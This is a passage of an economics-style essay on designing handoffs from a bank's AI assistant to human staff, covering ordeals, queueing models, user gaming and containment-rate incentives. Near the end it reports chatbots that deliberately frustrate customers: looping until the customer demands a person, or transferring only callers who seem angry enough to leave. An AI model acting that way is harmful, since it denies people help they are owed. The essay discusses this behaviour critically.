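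The bank's figures don't justify much more than that. Even an ordeal that discouraged all 330 needless requests and none of the other 960 would save only about $2,330. If it cost each of those 960 customers more than about $2.40 in time and annoyance, it would do more harm than good. Losing one of them costs $13, nearly as much as two needless handoffs.

### A small application cost in Indonesia

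*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) tested a small ordeal in a real welfare programme. Indonesia's government pays some very poor families an average of $130 a year for up to six years. It can't easily observe how much a family spends, so officials estimate spending from the answers to roughly 30 questions on subjects such as roofing materials and motorbikes.

The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, officials followed the usual procedure of listing households that might qualify, questioning them at home and enrolling those that passed. In the other, families had to travel to a registration site and queue to answer the same questions, and officials later visited many of those who passed to check their answers. Applying cost a household about $1.70 on average in time and money.

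Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received benefits in the villages that required an application, compared with 7% in the others. In the richer half of the population, where nobody should have qualified, 1% received benefits in the application villages and 2.5% in the others. The application put off some people who needed the money, since only about 60% of the very poor applied. But the usual procedure missed even more, because many poor families never got onto the officials' lists. Letting users ask for a person could likewise help the hard cases that the bank's detector misses.

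Making the ordeal harder did not improve the results. The researchers randomly assigned villages a registration site that was either close (0.27 km away on average) or farther away (1.83 km). About 15% more households applied when the site was close. The longer trip seemed to discourage rich and poor households equally, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

Alatas and colleagues explain both results with a statistical model of the decision to apply. Richer households mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the test. A household with median spending had only a 3.6% chance of passing. Households also behaved as if applying had a further cost of about $8, well above the measured cost of time and travel.

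The experiment shows that small hurdles can deter people without a real need when they expect to fail a later check, but not that hurdles deter them on their own. A customer who asks the bank for a person faces no such check and is certain to reach someone if the bank has enough staff.

It also helped that villagers knew roughly what the check involved. Before registration, facilitators held meetings where they explained that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions. Alatas and colleagues consider these meetings integral to what they tested. A bank can give similar information without adding friction by telling customers which requests the AI can complete immediately and which usually need staff.

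### Office closures that put off the wrong people

Evidence from US disability benefits is much less favourable to ordeals. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 closures of local Social Security offices. Staff at these offices help people file disability claims but don't make the medical decisions, so a closure made applying harder without changing who qualified. The researchers compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

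After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly discouraged people who didn't qualify, awards would have fallen by less than applications. The table shows which people no longer applied.

| Outcome of the claim | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Refused at first, then approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, recovery possible or expected | 17% |
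| Approved at first, recovery not expected | 3% |

(Deshpande and Li read logarithmic changes directly as percentages, which overstates the larger falls. The 34% is really about 29%, and the 16% fall in awards is about 14%.)

The most severely disabled people applied almost as often as before. Applications fell most among people who had a valid claim but would have had to appeal to win it. They may have doubted their chances. A bank customer with an unusual problem is in a similar position, because they can't tell in advance whether anyone can help.

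Poorer and less educated people were also more likely to give up. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and by 4% among those who had earned more than $25,000.

Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, only 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. With the added congestion, the average walk-in wait rose by less than five minutes and claims took only about three and a half days longer to process, yet people on the edge of applying behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour. Few of them could have earned close to that, so the expected hassle probably put them off more than the lost time did.

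The closures cost society an estimated 5.4 times as much as they saved. This estimate is based on the assumption that the government's standard for who deserves benefits is correct. If only the most severely disabled people deserved benefits, the closures would have done more good than harm.

Deshpande and Li also show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model can give the opposite result when an ordeal takes mental effort instead of time. High earners lose more money by queuing, but a complicated form may be hardest for the people the programme is meant to help. Getting past a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding you is more like filling in the form than queuing. A disability claim is worth far more than most calls to a bank, so the percentages won't carry over, but I expect the same groups of people to drop out.

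### What each kind of friction deters

An immediate transfer deters nobody from asking for a person, so the bank pays $7 for every needless request. This is reasonable when delay could be costly, as with suspected fraud.

Letting the AI try once first mainly filters out people whose problem it can solve on the spot. Suppose all 1,295 customers ask for a person at the start, and one attempt takes $1 of each customer's time. The attempt costs $1,295 and saves about $2,330 by resolving 330 cases. A second attempt would cost another $960 and save nothing, because the AI can't help the customers who are left. Even the first attempt stops being worthwhile if about 80 of those 960 customers, or one in twelve, give up during it. The system should therefore promise a person straight after the attempt, and skip the attempt for anyone who has already had one or who struggles to use the system.

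Dada and colleagues model a more flexible approach, in which human gatekeepers decide after each failed attempt whether to try again or transfer the customer. The best choice depends on how many attempts they have made and how busy everyone is. A fixed limit of one attempt is somewhat less efficient, but customers can understand and rely on it.

A scheduled callback deters people who want something minor done now, since few would book a call for tomorrow to hear their balance. But it also shuts out people with real problems who can't answer at the appointed time. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, requires applicants to complete an interview, for example. In Los Angeles in 2018–2019, officials denied 33.7% of applications over missed interviews and only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*.

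*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 65,000 SNAP applicants in Los Angeles. Letting people start the interview themselves raised approvals by 6 percentage points and doubled early approvals. Applicants still got a scheduled time but could also call in when it suited them (Moynihan, *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*).

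The date of the appointment matters too. People receiving SNAP have to renew by the end of a set month. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2019) found that they were 20% less likely to renew if their interview was at the end of that month instead of the beginning. Most of those who failed to renew because of a late interview later reapplied successfully, so they had probably been eligible all along. A bank that offers callbacks should call soon, give the customer a direct number to call back, and keep the case open after a missed call.

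Giving people a shorter wait for staff after the AI fails than if they skip it discourages skipping, but it also gives them a reason to make the AI fail. The 10% shorter wait that Kagan and colleagues modelled would be worth only 40 cents at the bank, so nobody would spend $1 faking a failure to get it. If the bank instead cut the cost of waiting from $4 to $1, a faker would come out $2 ahead.

Limits on repeated use deter habitual callers, but they also block the customers with the best reason to ask again, those whose problems staff failed to solve. The bank has 187 of these customers a day, and a limit of one request a week would stop them from promptly asking again, along with anyone in a long dispute. It would be safer to send repeat callers back to whoever handled their case, and to require the AI to try first only for customers whose recent requests staff have repeatedly recorded as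 needless.

The bank can also decide who goes first using facts it can verify, such as a large payment that left the account an hour ago or a card it has blocked. This deters people from inventing an emergency because, like the richer households in Indonesia, they can expect to fail the check. Honest customers lose nothing if their problem shows up in the records, but some urgent problems don't. For example, a customer whom a scammer is pressuring to make a payment may not have sent anything yet. The bank should therefore move people up the queue when it can verify such facts, but let customers without them keep their place.

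Of these measures, letting the AI make one attempt and setting priority by verified facts look best for the bank, because they burden customers with real problems the least. Callbacks are a useful option for people who prefer them.

### When the person can bend the rules

A customer may also want a person because people are more lenient than the AI. Suppose the AI correctly says that a $30 late fee applies, but staff can waive it and do so half the time. Reaching a person is then worth $15 on average, before counting the wait. Making the AI more accurate won't reduce that benefit, and an open route could fill up with people disputing fees.

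Some customers will have a good case. Someone who missed a payment because they were in hospital, for example, needs to reach a person who can make an exception. But if staff waive half of all fees for anyone who complains, customers who don't complain pay more for no good reason, and they may well be the ones who find it hardest to argue with a bank.

The bank can reduce this incentive by applying the same standard on both routes. If staff would waive a first late fee for any customer with a clean record, the AI should too. Staff can keep their discretion for circumstances the AI can't judge, such as a bereavement, and note why they used it. Removing all discretion would also stop customers from asking for a person just to get a more lenient decision, but staff then couldn't help a customer whom the rule treats unfairly.

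Approvals need more care, because the person who benefits may not be the customer. A thief who wants to unlock someone else's account will choose whichever route has the weaker identity check. Suppose 20 impostors a day each try to steal $2,000, and the AI's check lets 1% through. If staff are equally strict, the expected loss is $400 a day. If staff let 5% through, all the impostors will ask for a person, and the expected loss rises to $2,000 a day.

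Both routes should therefore require equally strong proof of identity for the same action. The method can differ, since a customer who can't use a face scan needs another way to prove who they are. Staff shouldn't demand more proof than the AI does, because that would penalise honest customers for asking for a person.

### What to record, and what to do when nobody is available

The system should record why each handoff happened, with separate categories for a plain request, low confidence, repeated misunderstanding and a rule about the subject. If the bank records a plain request as a failure of the AI, it will later train its detector to treat ordinary conversations as hard ones. The person who takes the case should add whether they solved it and whether the AI could have. The bank can then estimate whether the AI would have failed at least 35% of the people who ask for a human.

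The record should also separate what the customer said from what the system checked. If a summary says "customer confirmed the payment is genuine", a busy reviewer may mistake the customer's claim for a verified fact. The record should leave out guesses about motive. Noting that someone is suspected of faking could make staff less willing to help, and most such guesses would be wrong.

The bank also needs a safe default for when nobody is available. For an ordinary service problem, the system should keep the case open, tell the customer when a person will reply, and pause any deadline that depends on the answer. Under this rule, the cardholder who complained to the CFPB about going in circles on the day a payment was due would not have faced a late fee for the bank's delay. Pausing the deadline also keeps the bank from profiting from late fees when it leaves the line unstaffed.

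For approvals, the system should hold actions that can't be undone and go ahead with protective ones that are easy to reverse, such as freezing a lost card. If the default were to approve, fraudsters would call at night. Suppose holding a genuine $2,000 payment until morning costs the customer $20, and releasing a fraudulent one loses the full amount. Holding the payment is then cheaper when the chance of fraud is above about 1%. A late payment can cost much more than $20, such as when it is a house deposit, so the bank should have someone on call for those cases and set a deadline for their decision.

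## Matching handoffs to the people available

Letting customers switch to a person is only useful if someone reaches them in reasonable time. So far the bank has paid a fixed $6 for each handoff, but that figure leaves out the longer wait each handoff causes for other customers.

### How two extra cases an hour triple the wait

Suppose one of the bank's specialists clears an average of 10 cases an hour, and 7 arrive. These and the later figures for the desk are illustrative. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and vary in length in a standard way, the average time from joining the queue to finishing is

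1 / (service rate − arrival rate) = 1 / (10 − 7) hours = 20 minutes.

The customer spends 14 of those minutes waiting and 6 with the specialist. If two forced handoffs an hour join the queue, the average time rises to 1 / (10 − 9) = 1 hour, so a 29% increase in arrivals triples the time. The specialist is then free only 10% of the time, down from 30%, which leaves less room to catch up after a busy spell. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue would keep growing.

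Honest customers bear most of this. The seven who arrive each hour spend an extra 40 minutes each, or 280 in total, while the two fakers spend 120 between them.

### What a handoff costs when others are waiting

To adjust Chow's rule for this, the bank needs to know how much waiting one more case causes. Suppose n cases are already at the desk, including the one the specialist is working on, and the new customer lets everyone else go first, even people who arrive later. In this model, changing the order doesn't change the total time that customers spend waiting. Nobody else is delayed, so the new customer's wait equals all the waiting the case adds. That customer leaves only once the desk is clear. The backlog shrinks by an average of 10 − 7 = 3 cases an hour, so clearing all n + 1 cases takes an average of (n + 1)/3 hours.

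That is 20 minutes for each case at the desk, counting the new one. If a customer's time is worth $12 an hour, each 20 minutes costs $4, the same price for a wait as in the earlier examples. The bank should then hand over when

f > e + (h + $4 × (n + 1)) / L,

where f is the AI's chance of failure, e is the person's (5%), h is the cost of staff time ($6) and L is the loss from a failure.

| Cases already at the desk | Threshold for a $20 problem | For a $100 problem | For a $2,000 payment |
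|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 15% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 23% | 5.9% |
| 5 | Never hand over | 35% | 6.5% |
| 10 | Never hand over | 55% | 7.5% |

A backlog should therefore keep minor problems from reaching the specialist but hardly affect large payments. The thresholds in the table rise somewhat too steeply because they are calculated as if later customers join however long the queue is. If the bank turned some of them away too, the backlog would clear faster and each new case would delay fewer people.

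Forced handoffs raise the thresholds too. With nine arrivals an hour, the backlog shrinks by only one case an hour, and each case at the desk adds $12 to the cost of a handoff instead of $4. With five cases at the desk, the threshold for a $100 problem rises from 35% to 83%, so an honest customer whom the AI would fail half the time could no longer reach the specialist.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a more general version of this result. Their model tracks the number of cases with human reviewers and the AI's current reliability. For each new task, the system receives a risk score and either automates the task or sends it to a reviewer. It should send the task when the expected cost of an AI error is at least the review fee plus the future cost of adding a case to the queue. This queue cost rises as the queue grows, so the threshold for sending a task rises too.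 The model assumes that tasks arrive at random and that nobody manipulates the score.

They report that their policy cut costs by 55% compared with a fixed threshold in a simulated content moderation service, but the comparison looks unfair. Under the fixed threshold, reviewers had an average of only 0.22 tasks in hand, which means they saw 2–3% of all tasks when they had time for more than half. That threshold cost 58 a minute, and their own policy cost 26. A rough calculation from the same parameters suggests that a fixed threshold sending 38% of tasks to reviewers would have cost about 24, so a well-chosen fixed threshold can evidently do well when demand and staffing are steady.

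### A rule that counts the cases waiting

There is more reason to watch the queue when staffing changes during the day. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a social media platform where the number of reviewers varies. The system tracks how many posts of each type are awaiting review. It decides whether to keep or remove each new post for now, whether to send it for review, and which type reviewers should look at next.

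It sends a post for review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the expected loss in each period from relying on the AI, ℓ is how many periods people will go on viewing the post, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight. With a single type and a lifetime of 100 periods, their formula sets β at 1/√100 = 0.1. If r is 0.5, the left-hand side is 5, so the system sends the post if no more than five are waiting. The platform doesn't have to forecast arrivals or staffing, because the queue already reflects both.

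A fixed threshold can fail when posts arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose one post arrives each period, all posts are identical, and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. A fixed threshold must send either all of the posts or none. Sending none leaves every AI error in place, while sending all makes the queue grow until posts expire before anyone checks them. The rule based on the queue sends about half.

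Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an ideal one that has the same number of reviewers. In the worst case, the extra loss from a fixed threshold grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts, while the extra loss from their rule grows only with its square root. If posts lasted four times as long, the fixed threshold's extra loss would quadruple, while their rule's would about double. They also simulated a team that dropped from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time. Their rule stayed close to the ideal, while the alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted for expected arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue.

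Users in this model don't react to the rule either. If they did, counting each type separately would give the bank some protection, because a rush of fee disputes would raise the threshold for other fee disputes without changing the one for fraud reports.

### When a long queue is a reason to transfer

A backlog has the opposite effect if customers are waiting for the person who decides whether to transfer the case. In Dada and colleagues' model of human gatekeepers, the state after a failed attempt consists of the number of attempts so far, whether another customer has arrived and whether an expert is free. The gatekeeper can then try again or make a warm or cold transfer.

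These options allow 81 different rules for each failed attempt, but the best policy needs at most four of them. In over 95% of randomly generated cases, the best policy was simply to transfer after a set number of failed attempts, which depended on how busy everyone was. In the rest, this kind of policy was almost as good as the best one.

Dada and colleagues then add a waiting room with space for six customers and allow at most two attempts. The best rule, averaged over all the arrival rates they tried, was to transfer after a failed first attempt if at least three customers were waiting. Transferring the case frees the gatekeeper to serve the next customer before the room fills and the firm has to turn people away.

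An AI assistant doesn't need this rule because it can talk to everyone at once and has practically no queue of its own. The rule would suit the bank's general staff, who must decide whether to keep working on a case or pass it to a specialist. If a developer gave the AI this rule but based it on the specialist's queue, the AI would send the most cases when the specialist was busiest.

Customers in this model choose between the chatbot and staff by comparing the service they expect from each, and they can also leave. But they cannot fake a problem.

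Another option is to run the AI more often when people are busy. In *Learning When to Automate*, the system uses the backlog of each type of task and the type of the new arrival to decide whether to run the chatbot on the new task and which queue the human agent should serve. It runs the chatbot when the product of three numbers passes a set level: the backlog, the cost of leaving that type of task unfinished, and the chatbot's estimated chance of success. The system improves these estimates as it runs. The paper proves that its average extra cost per task, compared with a system given the true chances from the start, shrinks towards zero, as does the backlog per task. Arrivals are again random.

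In this model, the chatbot costs money and the agent's time doesn't, so the system leaves the chatbot off when few tasks are waiting. That would make no sense at the bank, where an AI contact costs $0.50, but the bank could make a second attempt with a more expensive AI model only when more cases are waiting. With five cases at the desk, a handoff costs $30 in staff time and waiting. A $2 attempt with a 10% chance of avoiding the handoff would save an average of $3 in handoff costs, as long as the customer didn't lose their place in the queue. Unlike a higher threshold, this reduces the load without keeping anyone from reaching a person.

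### Cases of uneven length

The wait also depends on how much cases vary in length. For random arrivals, the average wait before service begins is

u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m,

where u is the share of time the specialist is busy, m is the average length of a case and c² measures variation (the variance in length divided by the square of the average). At the bank's desk, u is 0.7 and m is 6 minutes. The simple model has a c² of 1, which gives the 14-minute wait. If every case took exactly 6 minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would be 7 minutes. A mix of very short and very long cases with a c² of 3 would make it 28 minutes, even though the specialist had the same amount of work.

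*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses this formula to show that AI can reduce the average time per case and still lengthen the wait. In its example, a case takes an hour by hand, with little variation. When the AI writes a first draft, a person spends half an hour checking it, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that later takes more than two hours to fix. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. With one case arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without the AI and 42 minutes with it. Above about three cases every four hours, the saving in average time outweighs the added variation, and the AI shortens the wait.

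Spotting forced handoffs quickly could limit the harm from faking. The hour-long average at the bank's desk is based on forced handoffs taking as long as honest ones. If the specialist could recognise within about two minutes that a case belonged elsewhere, then by the same formula honest cases would take about 25 minutes from start to finish, compared with 20 when nobody faked. The specialist should pass the misdirected cases to general staff instead of back to the AI, since some of these customers will have a real problem of a different kind.

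### When the AI becomes less reliable

The second part of the state in Wang and Rachev's model covers what they call reliability drift, where the AI starts to make more mistakes at the same risk score. This may happen, for example, because the bank has changed its fees and the assistant still relies on the old ones. Developers may need days or weeks to fix the problem, and until they do, the threshold should fall so that people check more cases.

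This result holds only if the increase in risk outweighs the increase in congestion. When the AI gets worse, more cases will probably go to people for some time, which makes each place in the queue more valuable. If that effect were large enough, the threshold would have to rise instead.

Wang and Rachev suggest lowering the threshold automatically when inputs look different from usual. This could go wrong where users fake triggers, because a wave of deliberate gibberish would also look unusual, and the bank would respond by lowering its threshold and making the trick work better. Using the error rate in a random sample of finished cases would be safer, because callers can't easily influence it.

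### The danger of a threshold that rises with demand

Customers often most need to reach a person when staff are busiest. If the bank's payment system breaks down, thousands of customers will contact the bank about missing money, and the AI may be unable to help most of them. A handoff threshold that rises with the queue would keep many of these customers from reaching a person.

Bartolucci and Vivo show this effect in a model where a reviewer decides which AI drafts to check. The state is the apparent risk of each draft and the average congestion, and the decision is how long to spend on it. The reviewer should skip any draft whose chance of containing an error is below

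θ / (κ × K),

where θ is the cost to the queue of an hour of the reviewer's time, κ is how effective checking is and K is the loss from a missed error. Risky drafts need more checking and cause more rework, which lengthens the queue and raises θ. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one example, the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of an error would get a check in the quieter setting and none in the more dangerous one. The drafts arrive at random, so this happens without anyone gaming the system.

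For the models that minimize total cost, this isn't a mistake, since checking one draft delays others. But Wang and Rachev, like Lykouris and Weng, assume that a case that doesn't go to a person never comes back. Customers often come back, as they did at Alibaba. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of failing a customer, and that a customer it fails returns within the same busy period and reaches a person. Keeping that customer with the AI removes only half a case from the queue on average, and a customer who returns reaches a person later and more annoyed.

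The bank therefore needs a cap on how far the threshold can rise. Wang and Rachev derive one from the highest error cost the operator will accept. Any case above the cap goes to a person, however long the queue is. Once the threshold reaches the cap, customers may have to wait longer or take a callback, but the system doesn't refuse them.

A cap also shows when the bank has too few staff. Wang and Rachev prove that if the cases above the cap arrive faster on average than people can handle them, every policy either lets the queue grow without limit or breaks the cap. If 11 such cases an hour reach a desk that clears 10, the bank has to add staff or reduce the number of problems. In a payment outage, a clear notice about when the money will arrive might help more than any change to the threshold.

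### How a long wait changes who asks

A long queue also deters some fakers. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, studied customers who see how long a queue is and join if the service is worth more to them than the time it will take.

At the bank's desk, each case takes an average of 6 minutes, and that much of a customer's time is worth $1.20. A customer with n cases ahead therefore expects to spend time worth $1.20 × (n + 1). The routine customer who underrates the AI expects to gain $9 from a person, and faking a trigger takes effort worth $1, so faking is worthwhile with five cases ahead but not with six. A customer with a hard problem gains $13 and would still join with eight ahead, even after the same $1 of effort.

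Faking can therefore limit itself, but only once new arrivals face a wait of more than half an hour. The wait also drives away people in need whose time is valuable. Someone on a short work break, whose time is worth $40 an hour, would give up with three cases ahead even if they had the hard problem, well before the routine faker would. The office closures that Deshpande and Li studied had a similar effect on people with valid claims.

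Naor's main result is that customers join queues that are too long, because they ignore the delay they cause for those behind them. Suppose everyone who comes to the desk would gain $13 and can join just by asking. They would keep joining until there were ten cases at the desk, but total benefit is highest with a limit of five. The longer queue reduces total benefit by only about $2.50 an hour out of $67. Naor proposed a toll to keep the queue to the best length, but a charge for speaking to bank staff would deter poorer customers first, even those with the same need.

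The bank shouldn't add delays to deter faking, but it should tell customers how long the wait is. Those with little need for a human then have a reason to stay with the AI, and the rest can plan around the delay.

### Letting the AI try while the customer waits

Customers can also try the AI while they wait for a person. In *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022) put each customer in the queue as soon as they ask a question. A chatbot then tries to answer it. If the chatbot fails, the customer keeps their place in the queue.

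The earlier estimate for the bank included a cost of $1 per customer for the time spent on a first attempt by the AI. That cost disappears when customers would have spent those minutes waiting for a person anyway. They also have no reason to make the AI fail, because that wouldn't get them to a person any sooner. The bank should let them keep their place in the queue until they confirm that the AI has solved the problem.

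Oshrat and colleagues calculate how many more customers such a system can serve without longer waits. The limit is s / (b × t) times the original number, where s is the average time a person spends on a question, b is the share of questions the chatbot can't answer and t is the average time a person spends on one of those. If the chatbot answers 40% of questions and the rest take a person 20% longer than the average question, the limit is 1 / (0.6 × 1.2) times the original number, or 39% more customers. This depends on the chatbot quickly recognising which questions it can't answer.

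They also tested the idea with 20 people who needed help with a computer-building game. One operator served 11 customers alone or 18 with the chatbot's help. The wait for the operator was about the same in both cases, but people with the chatbot got answers 44% sooner on average and were more satisfied. All but one of the customers in each session were simulated, so the test is weak evidence of how a real crowd would behave.

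### Protecting the desk from deliberate flooding

Long waits don't deter someone who floods the desk on purpose, particularly if software does the waiting. As a first protection, the bank can limit each account to one open case per problem and add repeat requests to that case. Unlike a weekly limit, this lets customers return after staff have failed to help. People the bank can't identify can go into a separate queue, with some staff time set aside for customers locked out of their accounts.

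Urgent cases also need their own queue, but splitting the staff can make every case take longer. If the bank reserved enough staff time to clear three urgent cases an hour and one arrived each hour, urgent cases would take an average of 1 / (3 − 1) hours, or 30 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the whole desk before the forced handoffs began. Keeping one team that takes urgent cases first works better. With one urgent case and eight others an hour, urgent cases would take an average of 12 minutes and the others 66. Even if a flood kept the specialist constantly busy, urgent cases would still average less than 13 minutes.

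This works only if attackers can't get into the urgent queue, so the bank should again rely on facts it can check rather than signs of anger. In *How Can (A)I Help You?*, an article from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, a researcher named Yu describes a "rat race" in which customers exaggerate their emotions because an AI has become good at reading them. Companies then give their resources to the wrong people.

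Other kinds of cases need some reserved staff time too. A common rule in queueing theory is to serve the longest queue first, with some adjustment for how quickly staff can handle each kind of case. Under this rule, a flood of one kind of case would take staff away from the others. In an example from Lykouris and Weng, the queue of text posts is always longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. The AI never learns that 95% of the videos are harmful, so it keeps them all. Their solution is to move a post of an uncertain type to the front when the system needs to learn about that type, with at most one such post waiting at a time. The bank could similarly guarantee each kind of case a minimum share of staff time, and release whatever goes unused.

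For approvals, the bank shouldn't raise the threshold for review as the queue grows. Otherwise a fraudster could send a flood of harmless but suspicious-looking payments and slip a stolen one through while reviewers were busy. If the bank instead holds every payment that needs a review until someone has checked it, the flood delays payments but doesn't get the stolen one approved.

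## What containment targets reward

The bank may have a legitimate reason to hand over fewer customers, such as a crowded queue, or it may be trying to meet a target for its containment rate. Its software can calculate this rate just by checking whether each customer was transferred. It therefore counts a customer as contained whether the AI traced their missing payment or they gave up after hearing the same answer five times.

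### What the target does to the bank's figures

Suppose the invented bank's managers raise the containment rate by ignoring a random half of the detector's flags. These figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative figures, per day | Baseline | Half the handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | 2,450 | 1,225 |
| Containment rate | 75.5% | 87.75% |
| Cost of AI and staff | $19,700 | $12,350 |
| Unresolved problems | 1,085 | about 1,768 |
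| Cost of unresolved problems | $21,700 | $35,350 |
| **Total cost** | **$41,400** | **$47,700** |

The managers' budget shows the $7,350 saving on staff but not the $13,650 increase in the cost of unresolved problems. The 1,225 extra contacts that the AI keeps all raise the containment rate, although it solves about 481 of them and fails to solve about 744.

Better accounting might not stop this. If the bank bears only $5 of each $20 loss, the extra unresolved problems cost it about $3,400 a day, but it still has a net gain of about $3,900. Halving the handoffs would lose the bank money only if it bore more than about $10.77 of each loss.

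Customers who call back can raise the containment rate further. Someone who gives up twice and reaches a person on the third call adds three contacts, two of them contained. If the bank had transferred that customer on the first call, it would have recorded one contact, not contained.

### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

Economists studied this kind of problem long before AI assistants existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them.

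One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The assumptions are that time spent on one part of the job makes time spent on the other more burdensome, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the owner pays a bonus for speed, every hour of careful work costs the builder money, so the builder does none. With fixed pay, the builder is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this type has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

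A bonus can be worthwhile when these assumptions are relaxed. If the measure is exact, their more general formula sets the best bonus for each unit of measured work at

M − s × U,

where M is what that unit is worth to the employer, U is what a unit of unmeasured work is worth, and s is how much unmeasured work it displaces. If the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes risk, a positive bonus should be smaller.

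An avoided transfer saves the bank roughly $6 in staff time, and a solved problem is worth roughly $20. When the bank halves its handoffs, 1,225 fewer transfers lead to about 683 fewer solved problems, so s is 0.56. The formula gives a bonus of about −$5, so the bank shouldn't reward its managers for avoiding transfers this way. A bonus would make sense only if each avoided transfer reduced the number of solved problems by less than 0.3.

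A containment bonus can encourage useful work. If a team corrects the AI's out-of-date fee information, more customers get the right answer and fewer need a person. But the bonus also rewards the team for hiding the option to speak to a person, which is much quicker than correcting the information.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest grouping easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the remaining tasks into another with weaker ones. The bank could pay one team a bonus for cutting the cost of balance enquiries and put people on fixed salaries in charge of the escalation policy. They also point out that an employer can restrict what people do instead of paying them to do something else. The bank could, for instance, forbid its teams from removing the option to reach a person.

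### When the hassle itself saves money

Unlike the employer in that theory, some companies may prefer that the unmeasured work isn't done. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) argues that companies can profit from organising customer service in tiers. First-level staff have little authority to pay out, and customers must go to extra trouble to reach someone who can, so those with small claims decide it isn't worth it.

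According to *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article about the research, hassle can be profitable even when removing it would add no staffing or other running costs, because the company pays fewer refunds. The article describes an Indian call centre for a seller of language-learning products, where first-level agents could not give any refunds and told callers who insisted on one to phone the US headquarters during business hours.

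Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that 100 of the bank's customers have valid refund claims spread evenly between $0 and $50, and that reaching someone who can pay takes each of them $20 worth of trouble. The 40 customers with claims below $20 give up, which saves the bank $400 of the $2,500 it owes. The other 60 get their money after $1,200 worth of trouble. Customers lose $1,600 in total, four times what the bank saves.

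A chatbot can replace the first tier of customer support. In The Conversation, Dukes and Zhu describe systems that estimate callers' anger from the tone and pace of their voice, and transfer them only if they seem angry enough to stop being customers. "They will only transfer you when you are about to explode," Zhu told the Minnesota Star Tribune (*'Your call is important to us'*, 2020).

Hassle can have a legitimate purpose. A shop that asks customers to bring in a faulty laptop can inspect it, which stops people from claiming refunds for laptops that work. A chatbot that repeats itself checks nothing, so it mainly filters out people with little patience or small claims.

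Dukes and Zhu's model shows that tiers can be profitable, but not how often companies use them for this reason. They interviewed call centre managers and looked at incentives at over a dozen companies, but the Minnesota Star Tribune reports that they relied on anecdotes and published reports rather than measuring customer service across industries.

### When competition and repeat business help

The model's result is weaker where annoyed customers can leave. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that companies that rely on long-term customers have fewer tiers and offer more redress, though they probably charge higher prices to pay for it. MSI's summary of the research, *Customer Frustration by Design?*, also warns that deliberate frustration can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits.

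A small risk of losing customers could outweigh what the bank saves by trapping them. If the bank bears $5 of each loss, it saves $1.25 for each customer it traps. If that $5 excludes lost business, and a departing customer would have brought in $500 of future profit (another illustrative figure), trapping customers loses the bank money when more than one in 400 of them leaves.

But competition works best when buyers can see what they want to avoid before they buy. Fehr and Wu (2025), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, ran experimental markets where sellers could make their products more complicated without making them more valuable. Buyers avoided the complicated products, which made this tactic hard to sustain. Someone choosing a bank can compare interest rates, but usually learns how hard it is to reach a person only after something goes wrong.

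Customers who stay aren't necessarily satisfied either. In the economics publication ProMarket, Azinovic-Yang, Kepler and colleagues report that US companies have come to expect longer customer relationships over the past two decades, mostly because switching has become more expensive. A bank could think its customers are loyal when they just can't easily leave. Public agencies often have no competitors, so a person who can't get through about a benefit payment has nowhere else to apply.

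### Bonuses for managers

*Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest article in Call Centre Helper from the software company CallMiner, compares containment with an earlier customer service target, average handle time (the average length of a call). According to the article, managers used to get bonuses for keeping calls short, and staff responded by rushing customers and disconnecting complex calls.

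The article also describes a customer who tried to cancel a subscription's automatic renewal. The chatbot detected that the end date in its records looked wrong, but kept repeating how cancellation was supposed to work. It transferred the customer only when they demanded it. The writer plausibly suspects a containment target, but a badly written handoff rule could produce the same loop. CallMiner sells AI agents and analysis tools. The article gives no figure for how many managers now get bonuses for containment.

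The people who answer customers can face the same incentive. Directly's *Customer Service Reinvented* describes a service that pays outside experts only when they handle an issue without needing one of the client's own agents. An expert who hands a difficult case to an agent is therefore not paid for working on it.

### What vendors count as a resolution

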